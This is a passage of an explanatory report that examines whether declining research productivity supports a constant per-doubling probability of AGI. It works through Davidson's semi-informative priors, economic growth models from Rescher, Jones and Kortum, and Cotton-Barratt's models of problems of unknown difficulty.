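# Does falling research productivity tell us the chance of an AGI breakthrough?

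## What the inference claims and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer program, or a set of programs, that could do nearly all the mental work people do. Forecasters have no agreed way to tell how much research it takes to build AGI, so they look for patterns in research generally. One well-known pattern, from economics, is that in many fields each step of progress takes more research than the last. Some forecasters use this to argue that every doubling of total research effort has about the same chance of producing AGI.

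The reasoning runs in three steps.

1. In the fields where economists have measured it, research productivity (roughly, progress per researcher) falls as the field advances.
2. So equal proportional gains need equal proportional increases in cumulative effort. If doubling all the work ever done on a problem bought the last 20% improvement, the next 20% will take another doubling.
3. So each doubling of the cumulative effort on AI has the same chance of producing AGI.

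Steps 1 and 2 concern quantities measured on a scale, such as the yield of a wheat field or the density of a computer chip, while Step 3 concerns a yes-or-no event. This report examines the inference from the scale to the event. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, makes that inference by adding an explicit assumption that each 1% rise in the technology level of AI, a single number for how advanced the field is, is equally likely to bring AGI.

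### Scales and thresholds

Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would charge. One system could do everything, or many narrower systems could share the work. A program that translated contracts as well as the best human translator, but at ten times the fee, would not qualify, and neither would a cheap and superb translation program that could not run a company or write a novel. The word "virtually" makes the definition slightly vague, but the inference requires a single date, the day some system first meets the definition.

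Incremental progress is improvement, which can be small, along a measured scale. A runner who cuts her ten-kilometre time from 60 minutes to 57 has made incremental progress, and so has a chip maker who fits more transistors onto the same area of silicon.

A threshold event has either happened or not. Examples are proving a theorem and finding a lost key, since someone who has searched half the house without success has not partly found the key. The threshold event this report is concerned with is the creation of the first AGI.

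The two can overlap, because reaching a given level on a scale of progress is itself an event. One example is the first time a chip holds a given number of transistors. For such cases, Davidson recommends measuring how far the field has come and how fast it is moving, then extrapolating. His own method is for forecasters who have no such measure or don't trust the available ones. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people count as the start of AI research. Once a year, this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and whether AGI has arrived. Davidson asks what odds they should give for AGI arriving in the years ahead.

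### Research productivity and cumulative effort

"Productivity" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of a measured output divided by the number of researchers working on it. Suppose 100 breeders raise wheat yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 breeders to achieve the same growth. Research productivity has halved, from 0.02% per breeder to 0.01%, but yield figures alone can't show this because they leave out the number of breeders. In their best-known case, Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

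By convention, the definition measures an advance by the percentage it adds, so going from 2 tonnes a hectare to 2.2 counts as much progress as going from 8 to 8.8, although the second gain adds four times as much wheat. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convenience, and remark that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Step 2 of the inference uses the same convention, since it is also about proportional gains.

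Cumulative effort, usually written R, is all the work that has gone into a goal so far, measured in researcher-years. Fifty people working for ten years add 500 researcher-years, as do 500 people working for one. The size of the workforce, which is easy to confuse with R, is the rate at which R grows.

An invented example shows how steps 1 and 2 fit together. Suppose 1,000 researcher-years have gone into wheat breeding, and another 1,000 raise yields by 20%. In a standard economic model of research, the next 20% increase then takes 2,000 researcher-years, and the one after that takes 4,000. The gain per researcher-year halves each time, which is the fall in productivity in step 1, but each doubling of total researcher-years still raises yields by 20%.

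How long a doubling takes depends on hiring. If a field has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years and keeps a steady staff of 100, its next doubling takes ten years, and the two after that take twenty and forty. If the staff grows by a fixed percentage every year, the total in the long run grows at the same rate, and doublings come at regular intervals. A doubling takes about 16 years at 4.3% a year, the average growth of research effort in the United States since the 1930s. It takes between six and seven years at 11%, the figure Davidson preferred in 2021 for the growth in AI researchers. So the rule can't be used to predict dates without a forecast of how many people will work on AI.

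### The chance per doubling

The chance per doubling is the probability that a threshold event happens while cumulative effort doubles, given that it has not happened before. Suppose a woman has searched for a lost ring for an hour without finding it. Her total search time doubles over the next hour, again over the two hours after that, and again over the following four. If the chance per doubling is constant, she is as likely to find the ring in the second hour as she is to find it during the four-hour stretch, given that she hasn't found it before that stretch begins.

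Now put the chance at a known 10% and let effort grow to eight times its present level. Eight is 2 × 2 × 2, so there are three doublings. The chance of getting through all three without success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and the chance of success somewhere along the way is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

The total chance over three doublings is less than 30% because the later doublings only matter if the earlier ones have failed. At the start, the chance that success comes in the first doubling is 10%, in the second 9%, and in the third 8.1%. Reaching a 50% chance takes about six and a half doublings, by which time cumulative effort has grown roughly 96-fold.

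The obvious alternative is a constant chance per researcher-year, where each year of one person's work is an attempt with the same chance of success. If we start again from 1,000 researcher-years, the first doubling adds 1,000 attempts, the second adds 2,000 and the third adds 4,000. For a fair comparison, we give the first doubling a 10% chance in both cases, which works out at about 1 in 9,500 for each researcher-year.

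| Growth in cumulative effort | Researcher-years added | Chance of success, if constant per doubling | Chance of success, if constant per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 34% |
| 1,000 to 8,000 | 7,000 | 27% | 52% |

The first three rows give the chance of success if all earlier work has failed. Eightfold growth in effort gives about one chance in four if the chance per doubling is constant, and slightly better than even odds if the chance per researcher-year is constant. After two more doublings, the figures are 41% and 96%. A constant chance per doubling means that a researcher-year in the third doubling is only about a quarter as likely to produce AGI as one in the first. The arithmetic works as it did in the wheat example, with a chance of success in place of the 20% gain.

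Davidson uses a smaller unit of effort, the trial, which is a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. About 70 trials make a doubling, so a 10% chance per doubling is about 0.15% per trial. His own central inputs imply a lower starting chance, about 6% per doubling.

The rule appears to make the first researcher-year in a new field certain to succeed, because any amount of work is an infinite percentage increase over zero. In a note to the edition that Open Philanthropy published in March 2021, Davidson avoids this by assuming that a small stock of relevant work already existed in 1956.

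### Known and unknown chances

In the 10% example the chance was known, as it is with a fair die. Someone who rolls a die ten times without a six learns nothing about the next roll, which still has a one in six chance of being a six. Nobody knows the chance for AGI in this way. Davidson assumes it is constant but unknown, so past failures are evidence about what it is.

He illustrates the point with a red button. A coin toss, whose result you don't see, has settled how the button works. If it came up heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if tails, a 1% chance. Your estimate for the first press is halfway between, at 40.5%. You press and hear nothing. Silence is more likely after tails than after heads, so the probability of heads falls from 50% to about 17%, and your estimate for the second press falls to about 14%. A second silence lowers it to about 4%. Your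 estimate has fallen even though the button's actual chance of popping has stayed the same throughout, at either 80% or 1%.

For AGI there are more than two possibilities to weigh, and Davidson uses a formula that spreads belief over all of them. If the first estimate is 1/N, then after n failed trials the estimate is

1 / (N + n/v).

The quantity v expresses how firmly the forecaster held the first estimate. Davidson calls it the number of virtual successes, because it works as though the forecaster had seen that many successes before the real trials began. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives an example in its guide to Davidson's report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). Someone starts with an estimate of 1/100 and watches 100 trials fail. If v = 1, the estimate falls to 1/200, but if v = 10, it falls only to 1/110. Davidson prefers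 values between 0.5 and 1, because he thinks a forecaster who starts out this ignorant should lower the estimate noticeably after a hundred failures.

If v grows without limit, the term n/v vanishes and failure stops mattering altogether. That is the case of the known chance, the die again. Davidson thinks it unreasonable for AGI and gives an extreme example to show why. Suppose the chance of success in any year starts at 1/300, and then 10,000 years of sustained effort produce nothing. With a known chance the odds for the following year would still be 1/300. With v = 1 they would have fallen to 1/10,300. (He does not believe that AI research really is a string of identical draws, with the same odds each time. He uses the picture because it yields beliefs he finds reasonable for someone who knows very little.)

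The distinction affects how to read step 3. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the chance per doubling is constant, but can't tell whether it is 18% or 2%, and gives the two equal weight. The estimate for the first doubling is 10%, just as before. After three doublings without AGI, the forecaster should think 2% more likely than 18%, and the estimate for the fourth doubling falls to about 8%. The initial estimate of the chance of success within three doublings is also slightly lower, at 25% instead of the 27% it would be if the chance were known to be 10%. So "the same chance" in step 3 refers to the underlying chance, and a forecaster who accepts the rule but is unsure of that chance will still lower the estimate for the next doubling after each one without AGI.

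## Before 2000: why research slows, and what that implies for breakthroughs

The idea that each doubling of research effort yields about the same amount of progress predates its application to AGI. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a version of it for science in general in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). In the 1990s the economists Charles Jones and Samuel Kortum each built a model in which progress gets harder, to try to explain why rich countries kept hiring more researchers without growing any faster. Kortum's model contains both a measured scale and yes-or-no events, so we can use it to check whether the third step of the inference follows from the first two.

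### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

Rescher counted only first-rate discoveries. According to a post by Owen Cotton-Barratt for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher observed that these arrive at a steady pace, while the resources spent on finding them grow exponentially, meaning by about the same percentage every year. Rescher inferred that the number of discoveries rises with the logarithm of the resources.

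A logarithm goes up by the same amount each time the quantity inside it doubles. Suppose resources grow by 10% a year, roughly the rate at which American spending on research and development grew after the Second World War, and a field produces three first-rate discoveries a year. Resources double every 7.3 years, so each doubling brings about 22 discoveries. In symbols,

F = a + b · ln R

where F is the number of first-rate discoveries so far, R is cumulative effort, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that differ from field to field. (Annual effort would fit Rescher's observations equally well, since it grows at the same rate as the total.) Rescher thought that science budgets would eventually stop growing. Each batch of 22 discoveries would then take about twice as long as the one before.

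*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) cites a second form of the law from the book, in which the amount of first-rate work rises with the logarithm of a field's total output, good and bad together. The two forms agree only if total output grows as fast as effort.

Wagner-Döbler tested the law on publication records from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, measuring effort by the number of people working in a field and success by the number of first-rate contributors. The law held for both subjects once they were mature. In their early phases, a square-root law fitted better, so four times as many people working in a field meant twice as many first-rate contributors. The ratio between the two measures also varied widely between periods, which suggests that the law is at best a long-run average.

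Rescher attributed the law to the limits of researchers' instruments. Researchers exhaust what each generation of telescopes or particle accelerators can reveal, and the next generation costs several times as much. That may be true of physics, but Wagner-Döbler found the same pattern in mathematics, which needs hardly any equipment. Whether research seems to slow down also depends partly on what one counts. When Wagner-Döbler counted all new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors, he found constant or even increasing returns.

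Counting first-rate work can also mislead, because a historian who lists the ten best results of every decade will find a steady pace whatever really happened. Drug approvals are a better test, since a regulator decides each case without a quota. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially, though he adds that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason.

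Even if Rescher's law is right, it doesn't give the chance of any particular discovery. A botanist who finds 22 new orchids with each doubling of her search can expect about 22 more from the next doubling, but this doesn't tell her how likely she is to find one orchid that she knows only from a drawing. It might grow by the path or on a cliff that she won't reach for centuries. To apply the law to AGI, a forecaster needs a further reason to think that AGI is as likely to turn up in one batch of discoveries as in the next.

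### Jones's idea production function

Charles Jones, who later worked with Bloom on the study of chip density, was interested in economic growth, and so in a measured scale. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the leading models of the time did not fit the history of industrial countries, and proposed a change to one of them. At the centre of his version is an equation for how fast technology improves, the idea production function:

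dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

A is the technology level of an economy or a field, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. L is the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) is what one researcher adds per year when A equals 1. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects the work of today's researchers.

If φ is above 0, past discoveries make researchers more productive, as when biologists with a DNA sequencer learn more in a year than those without one. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls this the standing on shoulders effect. If φ is below 0, past discoveries make researchers less productive. Jones compares this case to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If φ is 0, the two effects cancel out and each researcher adds the same amount of knowledge every year, however advanced the field is.

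For growth, however, the most important value is 1, because growth is measured in percentages. The table shows how one researcher's yearly contribution changes after A quadruples.

| φ | Amount added to A | Percentage added to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much | the same |
| 0.5 | twice as much | half |
| 0 | the same | a quarter |
| −1 | a quarter | a sixteenth |

The right-hand column is research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it, so step 1 of the inference amounts to the claim that φ is below 1. In the second row, a researcher adds twice as much as before, but research productivity has halved. So research productivity can fall without researchers achieving less in absolute terms.

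Earlier models, the best known of which is Paul Romer's from 1990, set φ at 1. Romer chose this value partly for mathematical convenience. He wrote that only evidence could settle whether opportunities for research were running out, according to *Draft for comment*, an essay on this debate for the website Roots of Progress. With φ at 1, the growth rate of technology is δ times the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate.

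Jones pointed out that growth had not risen in proportion to the number of researchers. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million in 1987. If growth had been 2% a year at the start, a proportional rise would have taken it to about 10%. Income per person actually grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% from 1950 to 1994 (Jones 2002, *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*).

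To see what value of φ would fit, divide both sides of the equation by A. The growth rate is then δL / A^(1−φ). It stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

growth of L = (1 − φ) × growth of A.

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%, then 1 − φ is 2 and φ is −1. If technology grows at a steady rate while the number of researchers rises, φ must be below 1, but how far below depends on the rest of the model. Jones's 2004 version allows for duplicated work by raising L to a power, λ (lambda), usually below 1. If λ is 0.5, 4% more researchers amount to only 2% more research, so φ is 0 for the same growth rates. Part of the slowdown then comes from crowding, which depends on how many people are working at once, not on how far the field has advanced.

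Other economists kept φ at 1 in a different way. In models by Alwyn Young and several others, a growing population makes a growing variety of products. If both double, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate, so the total number of researchers can keep rising without growth speeding up or ideas getting harder to find. Jones (1998) objects in *Growth* that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, economic growth speeds up again, and if it grows faster, the improvement in each product falls towards zero. He accepts that choosing between the models would require estimating these quantities. National totals are therefore weak evidence for step 1, and the case for it depends more on counts of researchers within single fields, which Bloom and colleagues supplied two decades later.

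In Jones's equation, A rises smoothly, without breakthroughs. When φ is below 1, A grows in the long run as a power of cumulative effort. This is step 2 of the inference and the starting point of Davidson's 2021 derivation. To derive a chance of success from it, we need a model in which researchers can fail.

### Kortum's search model

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, treats research as a lottery. Each researcher occasionally has an idea for how to make some product, and the quality of the idea is random. If the idea is better than every earlier one for that product, the researcher patents it and it replaces the old technique. Otherwise it is worthless. Kortum wanted to explain why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while, according to the paper, research employment grew sixfold.

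In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), researchers always draw from the same hat and learn nothing from past draws about where to look. This makes the mathematics simple enough to do here.

Suppose a field has made five draws, all of different quality. Because every draw came from the same hat, the best is equally likely to have come at any point in the sequence, so the chance that it came fifth is 1/5. By the same reasoning, the nth draw has a 1/n chance of being a record, meaning better than everything before it. For the thousandth draw, that chance is one in a thousand.

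Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records after n draws:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

Doubling the number of draws therefore adds about ln 2, or 0.69, records. The increase is 0.67 from 10 draws to 20, and 0.69 from 100 to 200 and for every later doubling. If a first-rate discovery is one that beats everything before it, this result is Rescher's law, and it follows without any assumption about instruments.

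By the same reasoning, each doubling of the number of draws has exactly a 50% chance of bringing at least one new record, because the best of 2n draws is equally likely to be in the first n or the last n. This is true whether the doubling takes ten draws or ten million, and whatever the mix of good and bad ideas. But this is the chance of beating the best idea so far, and that record keeps rising.

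If the number of draws per year grows by a fixed percentage, records arrive at a steady pace in the long run. Kortum uses this to explain why more researchers did not produce more patents. A rival explanation is that firms stopped patenting some of their inventions. Kortum cites surveys of research managers that show no decline in firms' tendency to patent, but he says that ruling out this explanation will take more work.

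Records alone don't determine how fast productivity grows, since they could be large or tiny improvements. That depends on how common very good ideas are. Kortum assumes a power-law tail, also known as a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a draw has a quality above q is

q^(−k), for q of 1 or more.

With k = 2, one draw in 100 is better than 10, and one in 10,000 is better than 100. The best of 100 draws is therefore likely to be somewhere around 10, and the best of 10,000 somewhere around 100. In general, the best of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/k). When k is 2, each doubling of draws raises the best by about 41%, because 2^(1/2) is about 1.41. Kortum cites estimates from other studies that suggest a much larger k, above 10, which would mean that doubling all past research raises productivity by no more than about 7%.

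This gives both the proportional gains of step 2 and a version of Jones's equation. If A is proportional to the cumulative number of draws raised to the power 1/k, then each further draw adds an amount proportional to A^(1−k), so φ is 1 − k. For k = 2, φ is −1.

Kortum assumed that good ideas follow a power law because he needed steady productivity growth from a steady flow of patents, not because he had independent evidence for it. That growth requires the average percentage improvement from a patent to stay the same as technology advances, and he showed that only a power law has this property. With an exponential distribution, where very good ideas are much scarcer, each doubling of draws would add a fixed amount to the best idea instead of a fixed percentage. So the model shows how random search could produce proportional gains, but the gains themselves are not evidence that research works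 this way.

In a later paper, *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones showed that steady growth doesn't require the power law. He treats ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so 20 ingredients allow about a million and 30 about a billion. If researchers can pick the best from a collection that grows this fast, technology can improve by a steady percentage even when very good recipes are as scarce as in the exponential case.

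### A bar that does not move

Now suppose that only the first idea good enough for some purpose matters, and that the standard for "good enough" never changes. In Kortum's simplest version with k = 2, if that standard is a quality of about 32, one draw in 1,000 meets it. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not an estimate for AGI.

Everything in steps 1 and 2 is true of this field. The typical best idea is around 3 after 10 draws, around 10 after 100 and around 32 after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the best by the same factor. Research productivity falls as the field advances. Records also become rarer, since the 11th draw has one chance in 11 of being a new best and the 1,001st has one chance in 1,001. (These are the odds before the drawing starts. Someone who knows that all the draws so far fell below the bar should expect new records slightly more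 often.)

The chance that a draw passes the bar, however, is 1 in 1,000 every time. A doubling after 10 failures adds 10 draws, which gives a total chance of

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%.

After 100 failures, the next doubling adds 100 draws and has a 9.5% chance of success. After 1,000 failures, it adds 1,000 draws and has a 63% chance. So step 3 is false here even though steps 1 and 2 are true, and a forecaster who assumed a constant chance per doubling would be badly wrong about the later doublings. As before, the chance per researcher-year is constant, but in this field research productivity is falling.

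Real researchers try the most promising ideas first, which would lower the chance of success on later draws. If the chance on the nth draw fell in proportion to 1/n, the chance per doubling would be constant, but the record of falling productivity doesn't show that it falls at that rate. Past research can also improve later draws. Kortum allows for this in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, although he points out that the improvement can't be too strong, or patents per researcher would not have declined. With such learning, the chance of passing a fixed bar rises from one draw to the next, and the chance per doubling rises even faster than in the example.

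As long as the draws stay the same, the chance of success per doubling can be roughly constant only if the forecaster doesn't know how high the bar is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the share of draws that would pass the bar could be anywhere from nearly all to one in a trillion, with each factor of ten in between equally likely. A trillion is about 40 doublings, so at the start each doubling of the number of draws has about a one in 40 chance of bringing the first success. After 1,000 failures, about ten doublings have passed, and the next has about a one in 30 chance.

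The table gives the chance of success in the next doubling for this forecaster, for one who knows the bar, and for one who is unsure of it by a factor of 100.

| Failed draws so far | Chance per draw known to be 1 in 1,000 | Somewhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | Somewhere from near certainty to 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 13% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33% | 3.4% |

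In the last column, failure has two effects that nearly cancel out. It lowers the estimated chance of success on each draw, because it suggests that the bar is high, but the next doubling also contains more draws. The chance that the first success comes on the nth draw is then proportional to 1/n, as it is for records. In the middle column, the forecaster is quite uncertain, but not enough for the two effects to cancel, and the chance of success in the next doubling rises more than tenfold. Even in the last column, that chance would rise to about a third after 100 billion failures, when few possibilities are left.

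Researchers began to study such evenly spread beliefs, or log-uniform priors, in detail in 2013. In Kortum's model, they are closely related to an assumption Davidson made in 2021. The number of draws needed is a power of the height of the bar, so a forecaster who considers every factor of ten in the number of draws equally likely must also consider every 1% rise in quality equally likely to reach the bar. Davidson assumed the same about AGI, with AI's technology level in place of quality. The forecasters in the three columns can agree on everything about the field, including how fast its research productivity is falling, and still disagree about the next doubling because their beliefs about the bar differ.

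## 2013–2015: estimating the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty

Between 2013 and 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Alex Mennen and Owen Cotton-Barratt derived a roughly constant chance of success per doubling without using any data on research productivity. They asked what a forecaster should expect from further work on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is, even to within a factor of ten. Their answers support step 3 of the inference independently of steps 1 and 2.

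### A Pareto model of the wait

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, forecast when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains before AGI, rather than when AGI itself will arrive. In *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein was a research associate, quoted their comparison with an aircraft, in which AGI is the take-off and the forecast is of when the plane will start to taxi.

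For the length of the wait they chose a Pareto distribution, the power law that Kortum had assumed for the quality of ideas. If T years have gone by without the event, the chance that another t years will also go by without it is

(1 + t/T)^(−α).

The shape parameter, α (alpha), sets how soon the event is likely to come. When t equals T, the elapsed time has doubled and the chance of no event is 2^(−α), whether T is one year or a thousand. So the chance of the event per doubling of elapsed time is constant, at 50% if α is 1, 29% if α is 0.5, and about 10% if α is 0.15.

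One argument for this choice comes from dimensional analysis. A forecaster who has no idea whether the wait will last years or centuries should reach the same beliefs whether they count in years or months, and only a power law has this property. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows how Laplace's rule can give different answers depending on the unit of time. Suppose two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Both use Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of an event in the next trial at 1/(N + 2) after N trials without one. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%, which is the Pareto result with α = 1. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit.

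However, ignorance alone doesn't determine α. Cotton-Barratt found it hard to see how first principles could determine it, and hoped to estimate it from a very broad class of problems that people had already solved. The parameter α plays the same role as the number of virtual successes in Davidson's formula. After a large number n of failures, both formulas give a chance of about α/n that the next trial will succeed.

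MIRI's announcement notes that a Pareto distribution gives more weight to the near future than a normal distribution with the same median. In 2013, 57 years had passed since the Dartmouth workshop. With α at 1, the Pareto distribution gives a median wait of another 57 years and a 15% chance of the event within ten. A normal distribution centred on 57 years, with a standard deviation of 20, gives less than a 1% chance within ten.

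In the same example, the forecast depends heavily on whether T measures calendar time or cumulative effort. If T is cumulative effort and α is still 1, the median wait is one doubling of effort. At 4.3% growth a year, that takes about 16 years instead of 57. The argument from units gives no reason to prefer either measure.

In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson argues that Laplace's rule and its relatives, including the Pareto distribution, usually overstate the chance of events that have never happened. Laplace's rule gives a project a 50% chance of success in its first year. Applied to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, it would have given a 50% chance of collapse within a year. The rule ignores what people knew before the first year. Davidson suggests starting from a lower estimate, as he does in his formula for AGI.

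That changes the chance per doubling. With one virtual success and a first estimate of 1 in 52, and assuming no earlier success, the chance of success is 14% between years 10 and 20, 33% between years 50 and 100, and 48% between years 500 and 1,000. The chance per doubling levels off only once the record of failure outweighs the forecaster's initial knowledge.

### Cotton-Barratt's single problem

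In 2014, Cotton-Barratt asked the same question in terms of resources instead of years. In his model, a problem has a difficulty, D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. His examples include an economical fusion reactor, a proof of the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and a machine superintelligence. The model doesn't cover giving every child a laptop, because people can roughly estimate what that would cost.

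Cotton-Barratt's suggested test for this sort of ignorance is that, for any X, the forecaster gives no more than a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X. On a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten has the same width, beliefs that pass the test form a low, broad hump. He replaces the hump with a flat distribution from x, the least the problem could plausibly take, to y, the most. This log-uniform prior makes every doubling between x and y equally likely to contain D.

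The width of the box is log y − log x, or log(y/x). Its area must be 1, because D has to lie somewhere inside, so its height is 1/log(y/x). By the time spending reaches z, it has covered a width of log(z/x), and the area covered is the chance that D was no more than z:

chance of success before z = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Going from z to 2z adds log 2 / log(y/x), and z has dropped out.

Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 1,000 to a billion researcher-years to solve, with the probability spread evenly across the six factors of ten in that range. The first 100,000 researcher-years cover two of the six, so they have a one in three chance of being enough. The whole range is about 20 doublings, each with a 5% chance of containing the solution. The last doubling requires 500 million researcher-years but is no more likely to contain the solution than the first, which requires 1,000.

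The 30% test also limits that share. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so a forecaster with a flat belief who passes the test can initially give each doubling at most about 9%.

The 5% in the example is the forecaster's belief before any work begins. After each failure, the forecaster removes the part of the box that spending has covered and rescales the rest, so the chance of success in the next doubling rises. With a Pareto distribution, that chance stays the same. The table compares the two, using an α that gives the same 5% at the start. In the last column, the forecaster also assigns a 50% chance that the problem takes more than a billion researcher-years or has no solution.

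| Researcher-years spent without success | Next doubling, box | Next doubling, Pareto | Next doubling, box with an even chance that D lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 7.5% | 5% | 3.0% |
| 10 million | 15% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 100 million | 30% | 5% | 4.3% |

The chance in the box column rises once few possibilities are left, as it does with the unknown bar in Kortum's model. If a forecaster doubts the upper limit, y, the chance hardly changes.

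Cotton-Barratt built the model to help funders choose between causes. In a follow-up post, he supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success before total spending reaches 100 times its present level. On those assumptions, extra research returns about $22 for every dollar. If the even chance came only at 10,000 times present spending, the return would still be about $11, because it depends on the logarithm of the multiple. He thought most of his assumptions would introduce errors of no more than a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to rank causes whose value differs a hundredfold, but in a forecast of AGI, an error of that size could turn a 5% chance per doubling into 10% or 15%.

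### When the flat belief fails

Cotton-Barratt called the box crude and described several cases in which it misleads. One is a problem with a large part whose size people can predict. Suppose a project needs 1,000 units of routine work plus an unknown amount of research, log-uniform between 1 and 10,000 units. It can't succeed with less than 1,000 units in total. The research has a 75% chance of needing 1,000 units or less, because that covers three of the four factors of ten between 1 and 10,000. The project therefore has a 75% chance of succeeding between 1,000 and 2,000 units. A vaccine for billions of people is like this, since the first few million dollars wouldn't pay for the doses, however good the science.

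Knowledge of a slow but certain method has the opposite effect. If a mathematician can settle a question by checking cases for 100,000 hours, its difficulty can't exceed 100,000 hours. Her probability distribution over difficulty may be flat below that figure, but it has a spike at 100,000 hours because there may be no faster method.

People can also often see that a solution isn't close. Nobody thinks that spending another $100 on fusion today will produce a working reactor tonight, yet both the box and the Pareto distribution give it some chance. Cotton-Barratt replies that this matters little to a funder, who wants to know how much extra money will advance the eventual solution. That reply doesn't help a forecaster who has to give odds for the next five years, because success may be visibly out of reach for that whole period. Fallenstein and Mennen avoided the problem by forecasting only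 the start of taxiing, after which researchers can see roughly how far they have to go and no longer need a model of ignorance.

The model also treats the difficulty, D, as fixed. Cotton-Barratt thought that allowing for luck and differences between researchers would change little. Forecasters later took up a separate possibility, that the difficulty changes as the field learns more.

### The law of logarithmic returns

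The single-problem model describes expected returns, but someone working on one problem will see nothing until it is solved. In another post, Cotton-Barratt argued that a field with many different problems should see logarithmic returns in practice, and called this the law of logarithmic returns. He found Rescher's version only afterwards, when he had better search terms from his own result.

The argument assumes that the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly evenly over several factors of ten, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. For example, in a set of 40 problems, ten might take about 1 unit of effort each, ten might take 10, ten might take 100 and ten might take 1,000. If researchers solve the easiest first, the four batches take about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. Each batch takes ten times as much effort as the one before but is worth about the same.

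Cotton-Barratt also tried an example with 100 problems of equal value, where the first has a difficulty of 1 and each is 5% harder than the last. The hundredth has a difficulty of about 125. He gives the total difficulty as 2,484, but that is the sum for the first 99 problems, and all 100 add up to about 2,610. Researchers who take the easiest problems first have solved 49 after 200 units of work, 62 after 400, 76 after 800 and 90 after 1,600, so each doubling of the work adds 13 or 14 solved problems.

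Real researchers can't always tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt therefore considered a field with 100 problems that divides its effort equally among those still unsolved. It has solved 16 after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return on an extra unit falls by a factor of only 1.4, where the law implies a factor of 2. Returns fall more slowly because each solution frees effort for the remaining problems. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. He suspected that this departure from the law was an artefact of the model, since work in a field usually raises new questions faster than it answers old ones.

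Returns can also depart from logarithmic because of the kind of work involved. They are better than logarithmic when a job consists of many similar pieces, as when clearing the second half of a rubbish heap takes about as much work as clearing the first. They are worse when progress means finding the best of many attempts and excellent attempts are very rare. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 attempts is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 is 3.9, and the best of a million is 4.9, so each hundredfold increase in attempts adds less than the last. When nobody has a plan for solving the problem, as with teleportation, doubling a small budget may achieve nothing.

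*Part 4* (2015) of the series compares the law with data. Besides drug approvals and Rescher's examples, it uses experience curves, which show that the cost of making a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The law accounts for this if spending on better methods rises in proportion to production and if improvements multiply, so that two improvements that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Cotton-Barratt admits that both assumptions contribute to the result. He also points to surveys in which quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption. People presumably buy the cheapest large improvements first, such as clean water, and luxuries such as mansions later.

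Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) have since analysed a much larger data set in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*. They applied an index of how much structure citations create among papers to 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020. The index rose in a nearly straight line while the number of publications grew exponentially, as we would expect if returns to papers were logarithmic. The index may not measure knowledge, however, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet widely accepted. They also found that the slope of the line changed at certain points, often near major breakthroughs, although the number of publications showed no distinctive change at those times.

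### A discovery that dwarfs the rest

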